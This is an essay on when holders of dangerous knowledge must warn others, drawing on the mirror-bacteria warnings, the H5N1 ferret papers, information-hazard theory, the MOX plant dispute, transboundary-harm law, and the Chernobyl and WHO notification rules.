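Publishing a warning about mirror life was not enough to inform the people who needed to know. In 1992, after a team in California made a mirror version of an HIV enzyme, two chemists at Purdue University, James Brewster and Michael Laskowski, replied in print that escaped mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life. They advised anyone who hoped to make it to think about this before starting, but almost nobody took up the point. In 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation and chose mirror bacteria. Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, quotes John Glass, a biologist who attended, as saying that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room.

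Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, had meanwhile begun studying the risk with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. In February 2022 he described it to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had made a mistake. Relman could not find one, and neither could the immunologists and ecologists he consulted. By early 2024 a growing group was trying to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. "We've all done our best to shoot it down," one of them told The New York Times (2024). "And we failed." Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant to develop mirror cells, gave up that work.

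Before the paper and its 299-page technical report came out in December 2024, members of the group briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, American research funders, the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments, and funders in Brazil. They reached the Chinese government indirectly. Glass told Ornes that they were trying not to "blindside anybody".

The collider reviewers wanted their machines to run, whereas several of these authors argued against their own research. That is good evidence that they meant what they wrote, but weaker evidence that they were right, because a foundation looking for catastrophic risks had helped bring the group together, and scientists who remained unconvinced had little reason to sign. Most of the authors began as sceptics, but that shows only that the argument persuaded them, and they still could not put a probability on the risk.

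Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody try to create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders not fund attempts. They wanted governments to prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and to consider monitoring sales of the building blocks of mirror DNA. They proposed no new restrictions on mirror molecules for use as drugs, and they invited other experts to criticize their analysis.

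The case for warning publicly about mirror bacteria depended on well-intentioned researchers being likely to make them first. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report warned that such research would probably lead to mirror life if nobody raised serious concerns. Scientists in several countries were working on the separate pieces, often without knowing of each other's progress, so private conversations could not have reached them all. Secrecy would have protected little, since the basic idea was already public and a malicious reader could not act on it soon.

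That last point is the weakest, because the delay is temporary. Smith says he now worries most about somebody who wants to use mirror bacteria to do harm, and such a person can learn where to look from a widely reported warning. In effect, the authors accepted some extra malicious interest in exchange for a much lower chance that a careful laboratory would make mirror bacteria without knowing the danger. That seems a good exchange, since the technology is at least a decade away. It would have been harder to defend if a small team could have made the bacteria within a year.

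### Objections and official responses

Some researchers think the danger is exaggerated. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist in Texas, told Ornes that he put it at about "position 382 on my list" of threats to the human race, although he wants the discussion to continue. Others note that some sugars, including some on dangerous microbes, already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system recognises both.

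Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, add the example of the anthrax bacterium, whose outer capsule is made of a mirror amino acid. A vaccine based on the capsule produced antibodies that helped immune cells engulf the bacterium, so the body is not defenceless. But this response lacks the T cells that normally strengthen and sustain protection, and they would not want to rely on it for survival. They also raise the possibility that mirror microbes already live among the roughly 99% of microbes that nobody can grow in a laboratory. If so, the living world may be able to cope with them, but there is no evidence that they exist.

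Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, objects mainly to how broad the proposed limits are. He thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that it is premature to halt early research that could benefit medicine. The dispute centers on the mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that would make mirror proteins. Adamala opposes building one because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to build one because it could produce drugs more cheaply than chemistry can. Participants at the British roundtable also warned that a ban on all mirror research could end useful work on therapies and materials, and suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA.

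Official bodies have mostly supported the warning about mirror organisms without opposing work on mirror molecules. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) lists meetings in Paris and Manchester during 2025 and notes that Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the recommendations that September. The US National Academies held a workshop the same year. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (University of Kent, 2025) describes a meeting where more than 125 participants discussed how oversight and public dialogue could keep up with the science. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe.

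In February 2026 a Chinese arms control association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation, jointly called for international safeguards. In March *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, urged governments to have them in place well before anyone can create mirror life. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes two symposia in Japan where participants agreed that the field needs safety management but wanted the rules to rest on evidence and open dialogue. None of these steps is a binding prohibition, but they show that a warning that gives no probability can, within about 18 months, change what funders and governments do.

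### The bird flu papers

Imperiale and Casadevall, founding members of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, find it reassuring that this debate began before any dangerous experiment. The dispute over H5N1 bird flu began only after the experiments had been done. H5N1 seldom infected people and did not pass easily between them, but by the end of 2011 it had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people with confirmed infections. That year, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked the board for advice.

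In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but omit the methods and other details that would let others repeat the work. The government was to find a way to give the full text to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need for it. In January, leading flu researchers agreed to suspend such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February, the World Health Organization gathered 22 experts in Geneva, who preferred full publication after a delay. They saw no quick way to decide who should hold the complete papers, who should vet applicants for access, and how to stop the details from spreading.

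On 30 March 2012 the board reversed its advice after reading revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's, and both appeared by the end of June. The board said that the revised papers did not seem to provide information that would immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations might help laboratories spot dangerous strains in birds. Fouchier had also made clear that the ferrets infected through the air survived, whereas early reports had suggested that the virus was both contagious and highly lethal. Michael Osterholm, a board member, disputed the outcome, complaining that the organisers had chosen speakers who favoured publication.

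Selective sharing also had practical problems. American export controls exempt research that scientists intend to publish openly, so a paper with restricted circulation might have lost that exemption. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his revised manuscript abroad. Countries where bird flu was spreading had supplied virus samples and expected to see the results. Fouchier had also already presented his work at a conference, and reviewers and officials had read the manuscripts.

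Secrecy also gets harder as the number of recipients grows. If each one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with 20 recipients and 63% with 1,000. A short list may work for a few vaccine developers, but worldwide flu surveillance needs a long one. Officials were trying to invent the arrangements after the experiments were complete, so the episode does not prove that restricted sharing must fail. It suggests that the recipients, legal permissions and means of vetting have to be in place before the work starts.

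### When the least cautious person decides

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* named these dangers of true information and distinguished several kinds. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, can be hazardous, and so can a general idea without details. Drawing attention to information that is already public can also make it more dangerous, because an attacker has many possible methods to consider and little idea which would work. A 2024 warning from Nobel laureates drew a great deal more attention to mirror life than the 1992 letter, which was little noticed.

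Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg later described a related problem, the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several well-meaning scientists know a dangerous method, and any one of them can publish it. Publishing would do net harm, with a value of −1 on some scale. Each scientist estimates that value independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. One scientist acting alone would wrongly publish about 16% of the time. With five scientists, the chance that at least one publishes is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%. This can happen even if nobody is reckless, because the outcome depends on whoever most overestimates the value of publishing.

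Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position should defer to the group's judgement. If the five scientists published only when a majority favoured it, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 3%. The mirror life paper came out of a similar process, in which scientists spent more than a year collecting objections before they went public.

But this calculation assumes that each scientist's errors are independent, and people in one field often share the same blind spot. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," Glass said of the 2019 workshop. A majority vote in that room might well have suppressed the warning, so the group that decides needs members from outside the field. Deferring to the group also makes more sense for a recipe than for news only that a danger exists, because nobody can recall a recipe once it is published. Others can correct an unfounded alarm,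 though it makes the next one somewhat less credible.

### That it exists, how serious it is, how to cause it

A holder of dangerous knowledge can therefore divide it into three parts and decide separately who should have each.

Warning people that a danger exists means naming the activity and the harm it might cause, for example by telling them not to build mirror bacteria because the bacteria might escape the defences of most living things. This is enough information for funders to stop paying for the work and for researchers to start checking the danger. Such a warning should normally be public and early, unless the idea is new and somebody could soon carry it out.

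Explaining how serious a danger is requires giving the scale of the harm, the evidence for each step in the argument, the doubts and the likely value of any countermeasures. Readers need this to tell a grave warning from a fanciful one. Because the 299-page report on mirror bacteria set out its argument, immunologists could test it and critics could cite glycans and anthrax capsules in reply. An unsupported statement that experts were worried would have given them nothing to examine. Most of this material can be public, but particular gaps in a country's defences are better disclosed only to the authorities who can close them.

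Telling people how to cause the harm means giving them working methods, designs or sequences. By default, the holder should not publish these details and should share them only with people who need them to build a defence or verify the claim.

The boundaries are imperfect. Simply knowing that bird flu could be made to spread between mammals gave every other laboratory reason to think the attempt was worth making, and the board's first recommendation would have left that finding public. Readers can also learn which components matter for mirror life from a list of those that governments should control. Such hints are of little use while the project needs a billion dollars and discoveries that nobody has made, but they will become more useful as costs fall. A holder of such information should therefore judge a disclosure by what readers may be able to do in ten or twenty years, as well as now.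 That favours narrow controls on the few steps that lead to a living organism, an approach that Gérard Escher, an adviser to a Geneva foundation, defended on a panel reported in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

### The six questions

| Question | Mirror bacteria | H5N1 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the information? | The scientists who recognise the danger and those who fund the work, as a moral duty | The research teams and their funders, as a moral duty; the US board could only advise |
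| To whom? | Researchers in every related field, funders, governments and the public | The public for the general finding; flu laboratories and health agencies for the details |
| On what evidence? | A plausible mechanism that invited experts tried and failed to refute | A completed experiment |
| What, and by when? | That the danger exists and how serious it is, before anyone can build the organism | The general finding promptly; a decision on the details before the work begins |
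| What may the holder withhold? | Working methods, if anyone develops them | At first the methods and mutations; in the end the papers appeared in full |
| What follows a breach? | No penalty for silence | No penalty for silence; Dutch export law restricted sending the details abroad |

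## The MOX plant dispute and the duties of neighbouring states

Physicists and biologists who feared what their experiments might do had at most a moral duty to tell outsiders, but a government has a legal duty to tell a neighbouring state when an activity on its territory may seriously harm that state. In 2001 Ireland tried to enforce this legal duty against the United Kingdom over a nuclear fuel plant that Ireland thought dangerous and the British government thought harmless.

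### A fuel plant on the Irish Sea

Sellafield is a nuclear site on the coast of Cumbria, in north-west England. In 1993 its operator, the state-owned British Nuclear Fuels, applied to build a plant there for mixed oxide (MOX) fuel, which blends plutonium recovered from spent reactor fuel with uranium oxide. The plant was built by 1996 but still needed approval to operate. The nearest point in Ireland was 184 km away, according to the United Nations' *Dispute Concerning Access to Information Under Article 9 of the OSPAR Convention* (2003), the published award from a later arbitration. In 1997 the European Commission concluded that normal discharges would give people in other countries a negligible dose of radiation, and that an accident of the kind it had considered would not significantly affect their health.

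Ireland objected to any further radioactive discharge into the Irish Sea. It also feared accidents and terrorist attacks at the plant and on ships carrying nuclear material, and complained that the United Kingdom had never properly assessed the risk of an attack. The British government approved the plant on 3 October 2001, about three weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The risk of an attack on Sellafield was unquantified. The site held plutonium and some people were willing to attack such targets, but there was no record of similar attacks from which to estimate a frequency.

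European law required governments to show that the benefits of any new practice exposing people to radiation outweighed the harm to health. The plant's finances therefore became part of the argument about its risks, because a plant that sold little fuel would have little benefit to weigh against its discharges. Between 1997 and 2001 the British authorities held five public consultations and hired two consulting firms to examine the business case. They published the consultants' reports with passages removed. The first firm had recommended withholding anything that would help competitors, break contracts or reveal the quantities and movements of plutonium. Ireland repeatedly asked for the full text, but the government refused, to protect the company's commercial interests. In 1999 the company discovered that measurements of fuel pellets at its demonstration facility had been falsified, which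 gave Ireland another reason not to trust the operator's figures.

### The order of December 2001

On 25 October 2001 Ireland began an arbitration against the United Kingdom under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Because arbitrators take time to appoint, Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a standing court in Hamburg, for urgent measures in the meantime. In *The MOX Plant Case (Ireland v. United Kingdom)* (2001), Ireland wanted the United Kingdom to suspend its approval of the plant, which was to start up around 20 December, and to stop related shipments of radioactive material through British waters.

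Ireland argued that starting the plant was close to irreversible, because nobody could restore it to its earlier state once plutonium had entered the machinery. It also argued that the precautionary principle obliged the United Kingdom to show that no harm would follow. The British government replied that the risk of pollution, if any, was infinitesimally small, and that Ireland had not proved otherwise. Seven of the judges said in a joint declaration that the two sides agreed on almost none of the scientific evidence.

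The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea refused to order the halt because it did not find the situation urgent enough to justify one in the short period before the arbitrators took over. It recorded Britain's promises that opening the plant would cause no additional sea transport of radioactive material to or from Sellafield and that no MOX fuel would leave the plant before October 2002. But the judges unanimously ordered both governments to begin consultations at once, exchange further information about possible consequences for the Irish Sea, monitor the risks and, where appropriate, devise measures against pollution. Each government had to report on its compliance by 17 December, three days before the plant's planned start.

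The judges based this order on the duty to cooperate, which they called a fundamental principle in preventing marine pollution, and on "prudence and caution". They required both governments to talk because there was a serious dispute about possible harm, without estimating the likelihood of that harm or finding that the United Kingdom had broken any rule. They refused to order the halt because they did not find the situation urgent enough, and they did not rule that the plant was safe. But the order named no documents that either side had to hand over, and left each government to judge what was relevant.

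No tribunal ever decided the main claims, so it remains unsettled whether the United Kingdom had adequately assessed the danger of an attack or told Ireland enough about it. The arbitrators suspended their proceedings in 2003 because European law might govern the dispute. In 2006 the European Court of Justice held that Ireland had breached that law by taking the case to arbitration, and Ireland then withdrew the case. The plant closed in 2011 after losing its Japanese customers because of the Fukushima accident.

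### Why Ireland lost its claim to the commercial data

Ireland had opened a separate case in June 2001 to obtain the deleted passages. It relied on the 1992 OSPAR Convention, which protects the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic. Under Article 9, anyone may ask a government for certain information about the sea without proving an interest, and the government must supply it within two months or give reasons for refusing. The grounds for refusal include commercial confidentiality, national defence and information hazards, where disclosure would make damage to the environment more likely.

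Ireland sorted the deletions into 14 categories, including the plant's capacity, its expected sales, the price of its fuel, the number of employees, the share of the plutonium already on site and the likely number of shipments. In July 2003 the three arbitrators dismissed the claim.

A majority of the arbitrators agreed with Ireland that Article 9 obliged the British government to ensure the information was actually disclosed. The government had argued that it only had to set up a national procedure for handling requests. Ireland then lost by two to one on what counted as information. Article 9 covers the state of the sea and activities "adversely affecting or likely to affect" it. Ireland argued that the consultants' reports were information about such an activity because they had led to the approval, which would lead to discharges. The majority rejected this theory of "inclusive causality",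 under which anything that helps an activity to happen becomes part of it. They found that Ireland had not shown that the deleted items described the state of the sea or were likely to affect it adversely.

Because the claim failed on the definition, the arbitrators never considered the exception for commercial confidentiality. The award is therefore no authority on whether a trade secret can outweigh a neighbour's interest in knowing about a danger.

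The majority's reading is convincing for the price of fuel and the size of the workforce, but less so for throughput and shipments, since more cargoes mean more chances of an accident or attack at sea. However, Ireland had claimed that every deletion qualified, and the majority judged the categories without examining what each one contained. A later treaty, the Aarhus Convention of 1998, expressly includes cost-benefit analyses used in environmental decisions. Neither country had ratified it by 2003, though both have since. The majority thought Ireland might arguably have won under newer texts of this kind, but held that it could not apply them.

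During the case, the arbitrators let Ireland's independent lawyers read the full reports in The Hague after they signed confidentiality undertakings. The lawyers could not make copies, and any notes had to be destroyed after the hearing. Ireland also requested access for its expert witness, Gordon MacKerron, but did not get it. The arrangement kept the reports confidential, but the lawyers who read them were not the people best able to interpret the figures.

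### What the 2001 articles require

A few months before the MOX order, the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, finished a general set of rules for such disputes, the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The articles apply to lawful activities that risk significant harm to another state "through their physical consequences". A release of plutonium plainly meets that condition, but harm done by an AI system might not.

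"Risk" in the articles covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The commission understood it as the combined effect of how likely an accident is and how much damage it would do. An activity with a one in ten chance of killing 100 people and another with a one in a million chance of killing ten million both have an expected toll of ten deaths, and neither is exempt merely because of its mix of likelihood and damage. The articles suit unquantified risks fairly well because they set no minimum probability, so a government can't excuse its silence by saying that disaster is unlikely. But it still has to judge, without a figure to go by, whether a remote possibility is a risk at all.

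The duties follow the life of a project:

1. Before authorising the activity, the state where it will take place must have an assessment of the possible harm to other states.
2. If the assessment indicates a risk of significant harm, that state must notify the states likely to be affected and send them the assessment, with the technical information behind it. It must then wait up to six months for their reply before it decides.
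3. The states consult, at the request of any of them, and look for acceptable preventive measures. If they fail to agree, the project may go ahead, but the state of origin must still take the others' interests into account.
4. While the activity continues, they exchange information about it in good time.
5. The people likely to be affected must also learn of the activity, the risk and the possible harm, and the states must ascertain their views.

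Affected states thus get a say in managing the risk but, according to the commentary, no veto. In an emergency, the state of origin must notify them without delay and by the fastest means it has. Treaties on nuclear accidents and disease are more specific about timing.

A state may withhold data vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, as well as data concerning intellectual property. It must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much as it can. If this rule had governed the MOX reports, the United Kingdom could have kept the sales forecasts but would have had to look for a way to convey what they implied for shipping. For example, it might have given a range for the number of voyages or shown the exact figure to a few Irish officials.

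The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who guided the International Law Commission's work on them as special rapporteur, explains in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly took note of them. Taking note creates no obligation, and the commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no convention based on the articles. They bind states only where they restate customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they regard them as law. The duties to prevent harm, assess it and notify neighbours have strong support in court rulings, but the six-month wait has much less.

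### From a minefield to the climate

Lawyers call the duties to assess, notify and consult procedural, and the duty to prevent harm substantive. A state can breach one kind while respecting the other, just as the company with the toxic cloud could warn the town without making its process safer. International courts have worked out case by case how the two kinds of duty relate.

The danger from the mines in the Corfu Channel case was certain, but in the Pulp Mills case of 2010 the International Court of Justice faced a disputed one, from a pulp mill that Uruguay had authorised on the river it shares with Argentina. Under a treaty of 1975, Uruguay should have informed a joint river commission before giving permission. The court held that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties but not its substantive ones, since Argentina had not proved harmful pollution. The mill kept running, and Argentina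 received only a declaration that Uruguay had acted wrongfully. The court also said that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment when a proposed industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border. *Duty to Notify an Impending Disaster on Earth and in Outer Space* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2025) cites the judgment for the view that prevention includes a duty to notify and inform.

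In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the Hamburg tribunal, advised on the duties of states that sponsor companies to mine the deep seabed. It held that due diligence includes precaution, so a state fails in its duty if it disregards plausible indications of potential risks, even when scientific evidence is insufficient. Of the rulings in this line, this one fits unquantified risk most closely, because the "plausible indications" standard requires evidence but not a probability. However, the chamber was discussing preventive measures by sponsoring states, and did not say that the same indications oblige a state to notify its neighbours.

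In 2015, the International Court of Justice jointly decided claims that Costa Rica and Nicaragua had brought against each other. The court said that a state must first determine whether an activity carries a risk of significant harm to a neighbour. If it does, the state must carry out a full assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the neighbour where that is necessary to decide on preventive measures.

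Recent advisory opinions on climate change extend due diligence to a danger that every state helps to cause. In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that greenhouse gas emissions pollute the sea and that states must control them with stringent diligence. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that the duty to prevent significant harm also protects the climate system, and that whether a risk is significant depends on both how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised the same month that states must produce and disclose information about climate risks. Advisory opinions don't bind states, but they carry considerable weight as statements of existing law.

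### The state that does not look

The 2015 sequence and the 2001 articles share a weakness. Under both, a government owes notice only once its own assessment has found a risk, so it can avoid giving notice by not assessing, or by assessing too narrowly to find the risk.

Costa Rica built some 160 km of road, much of it along a river belonging to Nicaragua, without an environmental impact assessment. The court rejected its plea of emergency and held that it had breached the duty to assess. The court declined to examine Nicaragua's other complaint, that Costa Rica never notified it, because without an assessment the question of notification did not arise. Costa Rica therefore avoided a finding on its failure to notify because it had also failed to assess. Nicaragua had not proved significant harm, so its remedy was again a declaration.

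Some invented figures illustrate a government's incentive to skip a risk assessment. Suppose an assessment costs 5 and has a 30% chance of finding a significant risk, in which case notification and delay cost another 100. The expected cost of assessing is then 35. If a government that skips the assessment has a 50% chance of losing in court, skipping is more expensive only if the penalty exceeds 70. For most governments, a court's declaration that they breached a duty is a far smaller penalty than that. The calculation omits the value of learning about dangers to the government's own people, which is often the better reason to carry out an assessment.

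The duty to assess risks is a separate duty, so a government cannot defend itself by saying it found nothing because it did not look. The seabed opinion also counts against ignoring plausible signs of danger. In the Corfu Channel case, the judges had no direct proof of what Albania knew. They inferred it from circumstances, including Albania's close watch on the strait, and said that a victim may rely more freely on such inferences when another state has exclusive control of the territory where the evidence lies. A court could similarly infer knowledge from a government's monitoring data or internal warnings, but it could not infer knowledge of something that nobody had investigated.

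Two judges in the 2015 case questioned the majority's approach. Joan Donoghue suggested that due diligence might require consultation at another point, such as when a state is deciding what its assessment should cover. John Dugard objected to deriving the duty to assess from the duty of due diligence, because a state could then argue years later that it had never needed to assess, since no harm had appeared. He wanted an independent duty, judged by what a reasonable government would have foreseen when it planned the project. The legal scholar Neil Craik links assessment to the duty to cooperate as well as to prevention. This supports involving the neighbour early, since the neighbour may know of vulnerabilities that the state of origin has overlooked. The treaty in the Pulp Mills case already required Uruguay to inform the river commission at the first stage of the approval process, before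 a full assessment existed.

The 2001 articles also let the neighbour start the process. A state with reasonable grounds to believe it faces a significant risk may send the state of origin a documented explanation of its fears and ask to be notified. If the state of origin refuses, it must give documented reasons and, on request, enter into consultations. If the parties cannot settle a dispute within six months, either may demand an impartial fact-finding commission, whose report they must consider in good faith. This procedure helps with visible projects such as roads or nuclear plants, but it does little about a secret laboratory, because the neighbour must know about a project to document its fears.

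Another solution is to take the decision away from the interested government. The Espoo Convention of 1991, a treaty on environmental assessment across borders, lists activities for which parties must consider cross-border effects, such as oil refineries and plants that enrich nuclear fuel. The International Law Commission decided against making a list because new technology would soon make it incomplete and the danger often depends on how and where an activity takes place. Those are good reasons not to rely on a list alone, but a list can still prevent evasion in the cases everyone already recognises. The Espoo Convention also allows a state to take a disagreement over likely harm to independent experts. Romania did so after Ukraine began dredging a canal in the Danube delta, and in 2006 the experts found that significant cross-border effects were likely. In a resolution on areas beyond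 national jurisdiction, the Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, similarly called scientific institutions indispensable to determining risk objectively.

### When a third state knows

Another state may have seen a danger that the state of origin has not looked for. Dasgupta and Gupta argue that a state which learns of an impending disaster should have to tell the states in danger and those able to help, even if it did nothing to cause the disaster. Their examples include a government whose instruments detect signs of an earthquake in another country, and one whose tracking network shows that two other states' satellites may collide. In 2009, an American and a Russian satellite collided, leaving more than 1,800 pieces of debris at least 10 cm across, which threaten spacecraft of every country. Dasgupta and Gupta argue that states should owe the duty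 to the international community as a whole, so that every state has a legal interest in seeing it observed.

Proponents call this duty an emerging norm but concede that no comprehensive treaty imposes it. They rely on scattered treaty provisions, UN resolutions and the general principle of cooperation. They also note that states often share such information already, though not always as a matter of obligation. This weakens the claim about existing law, because a practice becomes customary law only when states follow it out of a sense of obligation. The duty is easier to defend as a proposal, because a state that has already detected a danger can usually warn others with little effort, and its duty to do so would not depend on whether the state of origin had chosen to investigate. Governments would still resist disclosing what their satellites and intelligence services can detect, so a workable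 rule would have to let them give the warning without revealing how they learned of the danger.

### The six questions

| Question | The 2001 articles and court rulings | The MOX and OSPAR cases |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the information? | The state where the activity takes place; perhaps, in future, any state that knows of an impending disaster | Both governments under the 2001 order; the authorities holding the information under OSPAR |
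| To whom? | States likely to be affected, and the public at risk | Each other under the order; anyone who asks under OSPAR |
| On what evidence? | An assessment indicating significant risk, including a low probability of disaster | A disputed possibility of harm was enough for the order; OSPAR required a request within its definition |
| What, and by when? | The assessment and the data behind it, before authorisation; news of an emergency without delay | Possible consequences for the Irish Sea, at once; OSPAR information within two months |
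| What may the holder withhold? | Data vital to national security, industrial secrets and intellectual property, while sharing as much as possible | The commercial data, because they fell outside OSPAR's definition |
| What follows a breach? | In Pulp Mills and the Costa Rica road case, only a declaration | No tribunal found a breach |

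## Chernobyl, COVID-19 and the treaties that set a deadline for warning

Governments have gone further than the International Law Commission's 2001 articles by accepting binding duties to warn of nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. They accepted the nuclear duty after the Soviet Union said nothing for almost three days about the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, and strengthened the health duty after China was slow to report SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, in 2003.

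### Chernobyl, 26 to 28 April 1986

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April. The authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat on Sunday afternoon but told no foreign government. By then the wind was carrying radioactive material towards Scandinavia.

On Monday morning a worker with contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 km from Chernobyl. The staff first suspected a leak from their own reactors. Other Swedish stations soon found similar readings, and the wind direction pointed to the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked officials in Moscow, who said they knew of no accident. At 9 p.m., almost 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl and that a government commission was at work.

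The most urgent danger to people far from the plant was iodine-131, which falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, where it can cause cancer, especially in children. Its radioactivity halves every eight days, leaving only about 9% after four weeks, so temporary precautions remove most of the danger. Farmers can keep cows indoors on stored fodder, and parents can switch to powdered milk. Doctors can also hand out tablets of ordinary iodine, which fills the thyroid so that it absorbs less of the radioactive kind, but the tablets work best if people take them shortly before exposure.

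Poland's monitors detected the radiation on 28 April, and the government began distributing iodine the next day, eventually to more than ten million children. If the Soviet government had warned Poland on the morning of the explosion, distribution could have started perhaps two days sooner, before most of the fallout arrived.

Most of western Europe would have gained less from early notice, because doses there were low. The people who most needed a warning lived in Ukraine, Belarus and western Russia. By 2005 doctors there had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people exposed as children or adolescents, and contaminated milk had caused many of them. A duty to tell other states would not have covered these people, because the government withholding the information was their own.

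### The 1986 convention

Governments adopted the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it entered into force on 27 October 1986.

The convention applies to accidents involving a reactor, a fuel or waste facility, or one of a few other listed activities. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape, and the release must be one that has crossed or could cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. The convention sets no minimum dose or probability, so the government responsible for the facility or activity initially decides whether the release meets this test.

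That government must notify the IAEA and the states that are or may be physically affected "forthwith", but the convention sets no limit in hours. The first message gives the nature, time and place of the accident. More detail must follow promptly, including the cause, the likely course of the accident, the size and composition of the release, the weather forecast, monitoring results and protective measures. The government has to provide only the data it has at the time, and it may report an "assumed" cause. It can therefore give notice before its engineers understand the accident, but it must then send updates. The IAEA passes the first notice on to its members, and every party must keep a contact point available at all times.

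The convention has no exception for state or trade secrets, though a government may supply details in confidence. Nuclear weapons are not on the convention's list of facilities and activities, and the word "military" does not appear in the text. Under Article 3, states "may" give notice of other nuclear accidents but do not have to. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states said in 1986 that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily.

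The convention imposes no sanction on a state that keeps silent. If a dispute remains unsettled after a year, either side can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins. Any ruling would come long after the fallout had landed, though it might establish who was at fault.

### Four questions about an outbreak

The World Health Organization (WHO) administers the International Health Regulations, whose predecessors date from 1951. Its members rewrote them in 2005, after SARS had infected 8,096 people and killed 774. China had faced wide criticism for taking more than two months to report that outbreak, according to the Congressional Research Service's chronology *COVID-19 and China*. The regulations now bind 196 states and cover almost any health threat that could cross a border.

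A government does not have to establish that an event is an international emergency before it tells WHO. It must report any event that "may" be one, and Annex 2 of the regulations, reproduced in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), contains a decision instrument for identifying such events. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or human flu of a new subtype requires notification automatically. For other events, officials ask four questions:

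1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO. Otherwise it reassesses the event as more information arrives.

Officials can apply Annex 2 without estimating a probability. The guidance breaks its questions down into facts they can check, such as whether health workers have fallen ill, treatments are failing or a patient has recently been abroad. An event can count as serious even if very few people are ill. An unknown cause makes the probability of an epidemic nearly impossible to estimate, but under Annex 2 it is itself a reason to call the event unusual, which counts towards notification.

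National authorities are supposed to assess urgent events within 48 hours, and they must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. If WHO asks about an event it learned of from another source, the government has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and supply the public health information it has. A state that discovers an infected traveller or contaminated goods from another country should tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable.

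WHO may use reports from doctors, journalists and other unofficial sources, but it must ask the government concerned to verify them before it acts. It must also tell governments who its source is unless it has good reason to keep that confidential. If the government refuses WHO's offer to help assess the event and the risk is grave enough, WHO can tell other states what it knows. A government that stays silent can therefore delay international warnings, but it cannot always prevent them.

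### Applying the instrument to Wuhan

*COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, reconstructs the first weeks of the pandemic. WHO's director-general set up the panel at the request of member states, and two former national leaders, Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, led it. The panel's chronology and one by the Congressional Research Service provide most of the evidence needed to answer the four questions as of 31 December 2019.

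| Question | Evidence in Wuhan by 31 December | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | 27 reported cases of pneumonia, at least one of which had not responded to the usual treatment | Yes |
| Unusual or unexpected? | An unknown cause, with laboratory signs of a new coronavirus related to SARS | Yes |
| Risk of international spread? | Some patients had no link to the market where many others had been; the city had direct flights abroad | Probably |
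| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | SARS had led to restrictions in 2003 | Yes |

The first two answers alone required notification. On 30 December, doctors also shared a laboratory report that showed a positive result for SARS. The virus turned out to be a relative of the SARS virus, but if officials had accepted the result, they would have had to notify WHO without asking the four questions.

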